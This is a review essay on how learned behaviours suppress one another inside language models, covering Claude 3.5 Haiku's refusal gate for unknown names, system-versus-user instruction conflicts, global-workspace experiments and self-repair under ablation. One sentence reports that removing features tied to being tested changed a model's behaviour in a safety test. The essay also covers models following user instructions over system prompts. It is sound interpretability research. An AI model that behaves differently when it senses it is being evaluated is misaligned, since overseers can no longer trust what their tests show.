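*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Anthropic researchers, gives the clearest case of one learned behaviour suppressing another. The model did not recognise the name Michael Batkin. When asked which sport he plays, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him. When asked the same about Michael Jordan, it answered "Basketball".

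The researchers traced both answers with a replacement model, which approximates the original using parts that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing*, a companion paper, describes the method. A network called a cross-layer transcoder learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers using features, here 30 million. For each prompt, the researchers drew an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature promotes or suppresses other features and the final answer. The graphs suggest the following steps.

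1. Features that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant activate a group of "can't answer" features. These promote an apology, so declining to answer is the default.
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, which add to the "can't answer" features.
3. If the model recognises the name, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features.
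4. The "known" features inhibit the "unknown name" and "can't answer" features, so the circuit that supplies the answer can determine the output.

With Batkin, step 3 does not happen. The word "sport" still activates features that push for the name of a sport, but the "can't answer" features outweigh them. The Batkin prompt therefore produces an output contest, whereas the Jordan prompt involves gating, with every "can't answer" feature inactive or less active than on the Batkin prompt.

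Lindsey and colleagues tested these steps by changing features in the original model. When they activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes answered with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". As gating predicts, the model produced the suppressed behaviour once the inhibition was removed.

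This kind of gate can misfire when a model recognises a name but doesn't know the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Several "known" features were weakly active for Karpathy, but none of the "known answer" features was active for Batson.

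Weak recognition can be enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the "can't answer" features always receive an input of 6 and add their activity to the logit of an apology, while a plausible guess at a paper has a logit of 3.

| Name | Inhibition from "known" features | "Can't answer" activity | Probability of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | 5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Batson | 0 | 6 | 0.05 |

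The guess has the same support in both rows. It wins for Karpathy only because the familiar name weakens the apology. In the real model, strongly inhibiting the "known" features on the Karpathy prompt raised the "can't answer" features, and the model eventually refused. Activating the same "known" features on the Batson prompt lowered the "can't answer" features, and the model invented a paper. The effect was stronger at higher activation.

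### How far the evidence for the gate goes

The replacement model gives only a partial account of the original. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs provide satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and describe the published cases as a biased sample. The graphs also treat the original model's attention patterns as fixed, so they could not show a "known" feature that acted by changing where a head attends. The gate may therefore have parts that the graphs leave out.

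Changing features in the original model provides stronger support, but not every measured effect is an independent check. Lindsey and colleagues held features at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that earlier features respond as the graph predicts. This method does not guarantee the changes in the model's answers, which they treat as the most important evidence.

Two results also fit the account poorly. Activating the "unknown name" features did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The interventions that did work usually had to push features well beyond their original activation levels, where a feature might change behaviour through routes the model does not normally use. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

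Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested how much this matters for similar features in Google's Gemma 2 2B. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had used sparse autoencoders on the same family of models to find features that indicate whether a model recognises a name. Steering with these features could make a model refuse questions about known names or invent facts about unknown ones. Che and Li reproduced the effect. When they added a push along the "unknown" feature's direction, about twice the size of the residual stream, the model left 79 per cent of questions about unknown names unanswered, up from 33 per cent.

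They then set the feature to a high value within its natural range at the name's last token. The share of unanswered questions rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. When they set the feature above its natural range, the share rose by 12 points.

Che and Li also swapped feature values between matched questions about known and unknown names. Copying the "unknown" feature's natural value into a question about a known name produced only 12 per cent of the normal difference in refusals, and doing the same with the "known" feature produced 5 per cent. Swapping in the other direction removed 7 and 20 per cent of the difference, respectively. None of the four effects was clearly different from zero.

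A single feature may be too small a part of the representation. Che and Li therefore repeated the swap with a direction built from the average difference between known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying this direction's value produced 89 per cent of the normal difference, but removing it eliminated only 7 per cent, possibly because other parts of the model carry the same information. In Gemma, by contrast, copying it produced 27 per cent of the difference and removing it eliminated 61 per cent.

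These results weaken the case for the gate in Claude 3.5 Haiku, because much of that case comes from the same kind of strong intervention. They don't refute it, since Haiku is a different model and the researchers changed groups of features in it. The natural difference between the Batkin and Jordan prompts still supports the gate, as do the inhibitory connections in the graph. The most useful next test would be to swap natural values between such prompts in Haiku.

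A model may also recognise that a name is unfamiliar without this leading it to refuse. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a model with a direction that perfectly separates fictional places such as "Norlandia" from real ones. That direction lowers the scores of words that begin a refusal, so in this model detection pushes towards an invented answer. Near the end of the model, a strong tendency to copy the place's name dominates.

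### Instructions from the system and the user

Developers often give a chatbot instructions in a system prompt, which should take priority over conflicting requests from the user. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides following this priority into three stages: identifying the instructions, deciding which one applies, and writing a response that follows it. A model could block the losing instruction at the second stage, or leave both active so that they compete over each word of the response at the third.

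Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible instructions, such as answering in JSON or in plain prose. Every model followed each instruction at least 94 per cent of the time when given it alone. When given both, the models followed the one in the system prompt between 10 and 96 per cent of the time, with Llama 3.1 8B the lowest.

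A probe could predict which side would win from Llama's activations at the end of the prompt. Its balanced accuracy was 97 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of wording. The outcome is therefore largely predictable from the activations before the model writes its first word. This does not distinguish an output contest from gating, because the probe does not test whether the losing instruction is still active.

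Balp-Straffon and colleagues steered four of the conflicts by adding a direction at layer 12. This raised the rate of following the system prompt from 13 to 53 per cent, not counting garbled responses. Adding the direction that best separated the two outcomes at that layer raised the rate to only 16 per cent. A direction can thus separate the outcomes of a conflict without having much influence over them.

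Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, measured how much each instruction contributes through each attention head. A head's output is a sum over positions, so its effect on a word's logit can be split between the system text and the user text. For example, when the system prompt asks for English and the user asks for French, one can compare how much each text adds to the logit of "Je". In some heads, the user text contributed more.

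In those heads, the researchers multiplied the values from the system instruction by 3.5 and those from the user's by 0.25. The attention weights stayed the same, so changing one text's contribution within a head did not alter the other's. Three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters then followed the system instruction 70–92 per cent of the time, up from 4–18 per cent. When the researchers instead added a sentence to the system prompt stressing its importance, the rate reached at most 32 per cent.

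In one version of the experiment, strengthening the system text in Llama 3.1 8B without weakening the user text raised the rate from 7 to 43 per cent. The losing system text was still contributing something that the researchers could amplify, which favours an output contest over complete gating. But the change also affects every later layer, where the strengthened instruction could inhibit features that support the user's instruction. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the heads they identified form a stable circuit for ranking instructions.

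### Contest, gate or undecided

The evidence supports different conclusions for each conflict, and in most of them one further measurement would help.

| Conflict | How it is settled | Measurement still needed |
|---|---|---|
| False statement against a fact, GPT-2 small | Output contest, with copy suppression opposing the false word | Recall activity with and without the false statement |
| The same conflict, Llama 3.1 8B | Undecided | Which components support each word |
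| Two facts learned in training | Probably an output contest | Losing heads' activity after ablating the winning heads |
| Sport against apology for an unknown name, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Output contest | Each side's effect at natural activity levels |
| Answer against apology for a known name, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Gating | Effect of swapping natural values between prompts |
| System against user instructions | Undecided, leaning towards an output contest | Whether features for the losing instruction switch off |

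Even the gate in Claude 3.5 Haiku has not been shown to be winner-take-all. Lindsey and colleagues describe the "known" features inhibiting the "can't answer" features, but not the reverse. The "can't answer" features also weakened gradually as the researchers activated the "known" ones, and no experiment tested names ranging from obscure to famous to see whether the change becomes abrupt near a tie.

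## Choosing one concept over another in the middle layers

Researchers at Anthropic have since run the near-tie test that is missing for Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals, but on concepts in a newer Claude model. They gave the model an input that was partly one country's name and partly another's. The early layers represented the mixture, while the middle layers represented one country or the other. This is the most direct evidence for winner-take-all selection in a trained transformer, although it doesn't show whether the representations of the two countries suppress each other.

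### Global workspace theory

The experiment tests a prediction of global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars published in 1988 to explain why people are aware of only a small part of what their brains process. According to the theory, specialised processes such as face perception and sentence parsing run in parallel without awareness. Information becomes conscious, in the sense that a person can report it and reason with it, when it enters a workspace that all these processes can read.

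The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe two signs that information has entered the workspace. One is the workspace's very limited capacity, which makes contents compete for entry. People concentrating on one thing can therefore fail to see someone dressed as a gorilla. The other is ignition. About 250 milliseconds after a stimulus appears, the brain's response either dies away or amplifies itself into a lasting state that spreads across many regions. A stimulus at the threshold can produce either outcome, but rarely an intermediate one.

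Ignition involves both a steep response and competition, in which content that enters the workspace keeps other content out. An experiment can show a steep response without showing that this competition occurs.

### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) looks for something like a workspace in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. It starts with reportability, searching for activity that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

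The logit lens is poorly suited to this in early layers, because later layers change how the model represents information. The Jacobian lens corrects for those changes by estimating what the later layers do on average. A small change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t spreads through the rest of the model and alters the final stream at that position and every later one. The Jacobian is the matrix of these rates of change. The researchers averaged it over 1,000 prompts:

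J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions, with t′ ≥ t

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling and W_U is the unembedding matrix. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. The output is a score for every token, and the top tokens name concepts that the activation tends to make the model output. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to any one prompt.

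*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, applies both lenses to Google's Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. After the text "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the Jacobian lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, then shifts towards "legs" and "claws". The logit lens detects "spider" only after layer 26.

Each token has a lens vector at each layer, the direction that raises the token's score. There are more tokens than dimensions, so some combination of lens vectors can reproduce almost any activation. The researchers therefore defined the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, can produce when added together in positive amounts.

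The J-space part of the activation is small but influential. When researchers separated it from the rest of Sonnet 4.5's representations of concepts, it accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Replacing it with the J-space part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for an equally large swap of the remainder. Removing lens vectors related to being tested also changed the model's behaviour in a safety test.

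These swaps don't test whether one concept inhibits another, because the researchers removed the old concept themselves. To test that, they would have to add the new concept without removing the old one.

### A word between two countries

For the ambiguity experiment, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues changed a token's embedding, the vector that the model starts from. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings:

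e = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

At α = 0 the model receives country B's normal embedding, and at α = 1 it receives country A's. The researchers used 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences, increased α from 0 to 1 and recorded the residual stream at the mixed token in every layer. They then calculated how far each activation had moved along the straight line from the pure B activation to the pure A activation:

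share = (h(α) − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

The share is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. It doesn't use the Jacobian lens, so the result can't be an artefact of the lens.

In the early layers the share rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to α. From about layer 38 it stayed near 0 or near 1, switching sharply at a threshold. The paper numbers layers by depth on a scale of 0 to 100, so layer 38 is a little over a third of the way through the model. The Jacobian lens gives few readable results before about that depth, and after about layer 92 it mostly shows the token the model is about to produce.

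The response sharpened between layers 21 and 42. The researchers measured how much α had to change to raise the share from 0.1 to 0.9. This width would be 0.8 if the share matched the mixture, and it fell steeply across those layers. Activity along the two countries' lens vectors switched over a somewhat narrower range of α than the rest of the activation, and its switch was sharpest at an earlier layer.

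The researchers also looked at the α that was most ambiguous on average for each pair. In early layers, most individual shares were near 0.5. About halfway through the model, the shares measured within the J-space had split into two clusters near 0 and 1, while many of those measured outside it were still near 0.5. In later layers, the shares measured outside the J-space had split too.

The two clusters add little to the evidence from the sharp switch, although they resemble what neuroscientists see at the threshold of awareness. In the brain, an identical stimulus can lead to different outcomes, but this experiment used different sentences and country pairs, each of which could have its own threshold. Suppose the thresholds are spread evenly between α = 0.4 and α = 0.6, and each switch takes a change of 0.05 in α. At α = 0.5, three quarters of the sentences would then be clearly on one side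 or the other, even though the model's response to each sentence is fixed.

Two of the four tests for winner-take-all competition have good support here. A small lead grows, since a mixture that slightly favours one country ends up close to that country's normal activation. The outcome near a tie is also close to all-or-none.

The experiment doesn't show that raising one country lowers the other, because the mixing formula does this in advance. Every increase in α adds more of A and takes away some of B. Nor does the share reveal how active each country is. Suppose each country has its own direction, at right angles to the other's, and an activity of 1 when it appears alone. If the activities are a and b, the share is:

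share = (1 + a − b) / 2

Activities of 1 and 0 give the same share, 1, as activities of 1.4 and 0.4. The researchers reported the lens rank of only the higher-ranked country, so the losing country's activity is unknown. They also didn't remove the losing country after layer 38 to check whether it still affected the answer, as the fourth test requires.

### Steep responses without suppression

Sharp switches between representations are common in language models. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the activations that two prompts produced after the first layer and moved from one to the other in 50 steps. At each step, they measured how far the model's final activation had moved. For the prompts "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the final activation barely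 changed at first, jumped near the middle and then barely changed again.

Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training. Models with random weights responded almost linearly, so the sharpness comes from training. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe these results as a winner-take-all structure, but Janiak and colleagues measured the model's final activation and predictions. They did not measure whether features for one prompt suppressed features for the other.

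A threshold for each concept would be enough to produce such a jump. Suppose the activity of a concept depends only on its own input x:

activity = 1 / (1 + exp(−40(x − 0.5)))

The table compares two concepts that follow this rule with the two-unit circuit at w = 2, starting from rest.

| Inputs | Separate thresholds | Mutual inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.88 and 0.12 | 0.55 and 0 |
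| 0.70 and 0.60 | 1.00 and 0.98 | 0.70 and 0 |

Separate thresholds and mutual inhibition both favour the stronger concept when the inputs add up to 1, as in the ambiguity experiment. When both inputs are strong, separate thresholds let both concepts through, while mutual inhibition lets only one through. An experiment to distinguish the two mechanisms would keep one country's embedding at full strength, gradually add the other's, and measure the two countries' activities separately. Adding an unrelated vector of the same size would control for the model's rescaling.

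The gradual sharpening is also consistent with either mechanism, because a competition that ran for several layers and a series of separate thresholds would both narrow the switch a little at each layer. If each of five layers doubled the slope at the midpoint, the final slope would be 32 times the original.

Some evidence suggests that models filter concepts separately. Because features' directions overlap, each active feature produces faint false signals in others. A model would benefit from ignoring those signals while responding to real features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, looked for such a filter in six open models. They pushed an early layer's activations in various directions and recorded how big a push it took to produce a large change near the end of the model.

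They compared pushes along one concept's direction with pushes along a mixture of two. If x and y are a push's components along the two directions, each divided by the amount that would be enough on its own, the effect reaches the chosen level when:

x^p + y^p = 1

When p = 2, the directions have no special status, and a mixture of two equally sensitive directions requires the same total push as either one alone. When p is above 2, the mixture requires a larger push. The researchers found p of about 2.3 for directions that represent concepts such as gender and sentiment, and about 2 for random directions. At 2.3, an equal mixture requires a push about 5 per cent larger than a single direction.

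The effect is too small to explain the sharp switch in Claude by itself, but it also occurs between concepts that are unlikely to compete. For example, steering along a combination of wealth and gender produced text that was both about poverty and coded as feminine. The model still responded more readily to a pure direction than to a mixture, even though both concepts could be expressed together.

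### Natural ambiguity

Mixed embeddings are also unnatural inputs. No token in the vocabulary has an embedding halfway between those of France and China, and during training the model received one definite token at each text position. The middle layers may have learned to correct slightly distorted tokens, which would pull a mixture towards the nearest real country. This correction would still be a form of selection, but it might play no part when the model chooses between two interpretations of ordinary text. A better test would use a word with two meanings, such as "bank", and gradually change the context from favouring one meaning to the other.

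Dehaene and Naccache suggested other tests in their commentary, which they first drafted before the ambiguity experiment. One of its headings is "Ignition remains to be fully demonstrated." They proposed showing a model images at increasing contrast to see whether concepts in the J-space switch on at a threshold while earlier layers respond gradually. This would vary the strength of one stimulus without a competing one. To test for competition, they proposed asking the model to hold two concepts in mind at once.

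In a later note, they accept that the J-space moves quickly to an all-or-none representation of one possibility and that the new results point to a limited capacity, but they consider it unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues report some competition for access to the J-space, but write that "it is unclear whether this mirrors the sharp, competitive 'ignition'" seen in the brain. They haven't identified the mechanism that determines which concepts enter.

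### How many concepts fit at once

If concepts compete for a limited workspace, only a few unrelated ones should be present together. The researchers first estimated how many lens vectors are active at one position. They added vectors one at a time to reconstruct the activation, and stopped when the next vector helped less than a random direction would. The median count was about 25 in the middle layers. Together these vectors explained at most 10 per cent more of the variance than the same number of random directions.

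Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, restates this as "a few dozen concepts at a time". But several vectors can represent one idea. After the model read the single word "shark" in a list, the lens also showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean".

The researchers therefore gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 tokens.

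| What the researchers counted | Typical number |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors active at one position in one layer | 25 |
| Unrelated list words present at a comma, in any middle layer | 6 |
| Unrelated list words present at a comma, in layer 79 alone | 1 or 2 |

As the list of unrelated words grew, the number that appeared stayed constant because older words dropped out. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model seemed to represent the category as a whole rather than remember 80 separate items.

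A change of category quickly cleared the old words. After eight animals, a single colour filled the top of the list with colours. In sequences of four 20-word blocks, each category disappeared within a few words of the next one starting. Words could last much longer within a block, so the new category cleared them, not the passage of time.

Some of this apparent competition between concepts is inevitable, because only 25 tokens can be in the top 25. If six list words and three related words for each take up 24 of the places, a seventh list word can enter only by displacing another token, even if that token's activity doesn't fall. The researchers found the same pattern with other cut-offs, so it doesn't depend on the number 25, but any cut-off based on rank forces some displacement.

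The old words could also disappear without being suppressed. After the list switches from animals to colours, attention heads may give less weight to the animals, whose representations remain intact at their own positions. The competition would then come from the attention softmax, and would be between positions in the text rather than concepts in the J-space.

Two concepts competed little when the model held both at once. The researchers asked it to copy an unrelated sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and farm animals. When one of these subjects appeared among the top ten tokens at some position, the other also appeared there with a probability of 0.46, slightly below the 0.53 they found when comparing separate prompts that each contained one instruction.

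A concept and a calculation did tend to exclude each other. With citrus fruits and the sum 3² − 2, the probability of finding both at one position was 0.09, compared with 0.29 for separate prompts. The answer to the sum reached the top five somewhere in the response in 72 per cent of trials, down from 95 per cent when the model had only the sum. This is better evidence of competition than the word lists, because the model also did worse at the task. However, the two subjects mostly alternated between positions, so neither eliminated the other from the response.

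A concept can also stay active in the middle layers when the model must avoid saying it. In one experiment, a sentence mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and the model had to name a country that the sentence did not describe. Removing the lens vector for France in layers 38 to 54 made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake. Removing it hardly affected the model's ability to name France when asked which country the sentence described. An equally large change to a different country's vector affected the mistakes much less. The model therefore used its representation of France to keep "France" out of its answer, whereas a losing concept in a winner-take-all circuit would have no further influence.

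### What the lens can miss

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly identify a concept whose name takes several tokens. For example, it shows "blackmail" only as "black". This limitation affects the capacity results more than the ambiguity experiment, which used countries with single-token names and a main measure that doesn't depend on the lens. The counts from the word lists may leave out concepts that were present but had no single-token name.

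An independent attempt to reproduce the lens on GPT-2 small and medium reported failure. The logit lens ranked the model's next token higher than the reproduced lens did at all 11 layers tested in the small model and 22 of 23 in the medium one. It also predicted the five tokens after that better.

The next-token result is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that in Claude, too, it is the worst of three lenses at predicting the next token, but the best at finding unspoken intermediate steps such as "spider". The result for later tokens is more of a problem, because the lens is supposed to measure effects on future output. Models with at most 355 million parameters may lack a developed workspace, or the lens may work less well on them. The replication did not include the ambiguity experiment, so it is not evidence against the sharp switch.

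### How abruptly information appears

Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, tried to measure ignition with a single number. Rahbar trained a probe at every layer of 12 models to detect properties such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and repeated this with inputs corrupted to different degrees. For each degree of corruption, Rahbar fitted an S-shaped curve to the probes' accuracy across the layers ℓ:

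accuracy = low + (high − low) / (1 + exp(−β(ℓ − ℓ₀)))

The index β is large when accuracy rises abruptly around layer ℓ₀. It averaged 130 for ordinary transformers and 69 for two Mamba models, which process text without attention. When the labels were randomly shuffled, it fell from 113 to 12 on average, so it depends on real information in the activations.

The index measures how abruptly information becomes readable from one layer to the next, whereas ignition concerns how abruptly a response changes as the stimulus gets stronger, and whether other contents lose the competition. A layer that computes whether a sentence is grammatical could produce a steep curve without any competition.

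Rahbar predicted that the index would be higher for larger models and clearer inputs, but neither prediction held. In the Pythia family, the index rose from 60 at 70 million parameters to 176 at 1.4 billion, then fell to 158 at 6.9 billion. In several models, it was highest when the input was heavily corrupted. Rahbar suggests that a model with little information either extracts it in one layer or fails, whereas a clear input lets accuracy build up gradually. That may be right, but then the theory fits both the prediction and its opposite, so the index is hard to use as a test of the theory.

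The fits are uncertain as well. An index of 130 means that accuracy rises mostly within about 3 per cent of the model's depth. That is less than one layer in a 26-layer model, so probes at whole layers can't measure the steepness accurately. Almost a quarter of the fits reached the maximum allowed value of 300.

One result fits the idea that loops help a system settle. Huginn, a model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly, had an index of 111 across layers but 235 across repetitions. However, this comparison also concerns how quickly information appears, not what happens to a rival.

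### Features that are seldom active together

Another approach is to look for rival features, which Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, defines as pairs whose activities are negatively correlated across prompts. Harshavardhan asked Gemma 2 2B factual questions 20 times each, then compared 200 questions on which its answers varied widely with 200 on which they were more consistent. Negative correlations were stronger for the questions with more varied answers in 2 of the 13 layers tested (0 and 12). The difference at layer 0 may reflect the questions themselves, because the model has done very little processing by then.

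As with the features for French and German, a negative correlation can arise without inhibition, simply because two subjects seldom occur together. If two features are never active on the same question, are simply on or off, and are active on fractions p and q of the questions, their correlation is:

r = −√(pq / ((1 − p)(1 − q)))

Two features that are never active on the same question have a correlation of −1 if each is active on half the questions, but −0.11 if each is active on a tenth. The correlation depends on how common the subjects are in the set of questions, so it can't measure how strongly one feature inhibits another.

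Harshavardhan then steered the model in layer 10 along the difference between the two features' directions. At the lowest strength, this changed the answer on 20 per cent of prompts, compared with 14 per cent for a random direction. The difference direction had a larger effect than the random one for 15 of the 20 pairs. This suggests that these directions influence the answer, but a random direction is a weak comparison because, as Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found, models are generally more sensitive to directions that represent concepts. A better control would be the difference between two features that are not rivals.

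Steering this way also can't show that one feature inhibits the other, because it adds one direction while subtracting the other. To test for inhibition, Harshavardhan would have to raise one feature within its natural range and measure whether the other falls.

The last experiment tested whether rivalry could predict if an answer was correct. The rivalry score had an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.808 for the model's ordinary confidence in its top token. AUROC is the probability that a correct answer receives a better score than an incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5. For this experiment, Harshavardhan calculated the rivalry score from the angles between the directions of the features active on a single prompt. Two features can point in nearly opposite directions and still both be active, so even perfect prediction would not have shown whether either suppressed the other.

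## How suppression misleads ablation and attribution

To find out what a component does, researchers often remove (ablate) it and measure how much the output changes. This works well if the rest of the model keeps working the same way. But when components oppose or inhibit one another, removing one changes what the others do, so an important component can seem unimportant. Attribution, which assigns each component a share of responsibility for the output, has related problems, especially when it relies on gradients instead of ablation.

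### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues ran into this problem when they ablated the name movers in GPT-2 small, the heads that raise the correct name's score in the indirect-object task. Other late heads, which they called backup name movers, then raised that score more than before, and the negative name movers lowered it less. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to missing parts. Researchers now call it self-repair when other components partly make up for an ablated one.

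McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled out dropout as the general explanation by finding the same pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers ablate the layer by replacing its output with output from another prompt. Across 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation also deprives later layers of information.

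Later layers compensated in two ways. When the researchers ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so removing a layer that added 2 to the answer's logit would lower it by only about 0.6. The share from each change depended on the depth of the ablated layer. After ablations at layer 23 of 32, almost all the recovery came from MLP layers lowering the logit less, rather than from other attention layers contributing more.

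Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads in several model families, using ordinary training text. They measured self-repair as:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3, which is called self-repair. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, but the amount for a single head varied widely from one token to the next. Sometimes the self-repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

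Part of the repair comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream and needs no reaction from any component. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling leaves everything else larger. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size after it, then:

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original logit is 10, a head adds 0.5, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.31 instead of 0.5, even though no other head or neuron changes its output. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this rescaling makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

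Rushing and Nanda traced another part of self-repair to what they call anti-erasure neurons. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x. Removing the head also removes the input that makes the neuron subtract, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. A few such neurons can account for much of the compensation. In Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most for one head restored at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of the cases examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in a small Pythia model, no single neuron ranked among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 per cent of tokens. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

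### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the components that seem to react to an ablation were already responding to the ablated component in the intact model. They call a component a counterweight if its contribution falls as the other component's signal grows. Ablation removes that signal, so the counterweight's opposition shrinks.

A single ablation cannot test this because it compares only two states of the model, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal gradually. They asked four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether factual statements were true. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In every model, a core of one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict.

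On each pair of statements, a core neuron has two natural activations, one per statement. If a is its activation on the current statement and m is the midpoint between the two, the researchers set it to:

activation = m + λ(a − m)

They call λ the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron is unchanged, at 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at −1 it has the activation that belongs to the partner. At each dose, they measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. They did this by giving the component the activation it had on the partner statement, with the core adjusted in the same way, and recording how far the right verdict's lead fell. The contributions roughly followed a straight line:

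E = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core is neutral. The slope γ is positive for a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and negative for a counterweight.

Suppose a core adds 5 to the right verdict's lead, and a counterweight has own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5.

| Dose | Core | Counterweight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | −0.25 | 2.25 |
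| 0 (neutral) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 (reversed) | −5.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

Neutralising the core lowers the total by 3.5, from 4.0 to 0.5. An analyst who sees only these two totals would underestimate the core's contribution of 5 and might report that a backup had switched on to supply the remaining 0.5. In the intact model, the counterweight was already adding that 0.5 from other sources, while also subtracting 1.5 in response to the core's signal. Neutralising the core removes both its contribution of 5 and this subtraction of 1.5, so the total falls by only 3.5.

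The intermediate dose distinguishes the counterweight from a real backup. A component that switched on only after the core had lost more than half its signal could also go from −1.0 to 0.5, but it would still be at −1.0 at a dose of 0.5, when the counterweight would already have moved to −0.25.

Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines using doses of 1, 0 and −1, then checked them at 0.5 and −0.5. The typical error was 9 per cent of a component's range. Of the 81 later directions they tested, mostly single neurons, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The match between the core's output weights and the later component's input weights partly predicted the strength of a slope, but not its sign. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked. That is far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, perhaps because changing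 one or two neurons shrinks the stream less than removing a whole head.

The dose scale also shows why ablation methods disagree. Setting a core neuron's activation to some value v amounts to a dose of:

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 3. Setting the activation to zero gives a dose of −3 on the true statement and +3 on the false one. Zero ablation is meant to remove the signal, but here it would reverse the signal on the true statement and exaggerate it on the false one. Replacing the activation with its average over many statements gives a dose close to zero overall, but individual pairs in the study received doses as large as 5.1. Copying the activation from a random statement gives a dose near 1 if that statement has the same verdict and near −1 if it has the opposite verdict. Some of the noise in earlier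 measurements of self-repair may therefore come from the ablations.

Ahmad and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task to test the account on components they had not chosen. They varied two name movers in layer 9, L9H6 and L9H9, and measured the known circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, all with negative slopes, and five of these were backup name movers. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two heads hardly responded. The last, L11H10, first contributed less and then more as the dose fell, because it responds to the name movers largely through L10H7. When they varied L10H7 together with the name movers, L11H10's response became linear.

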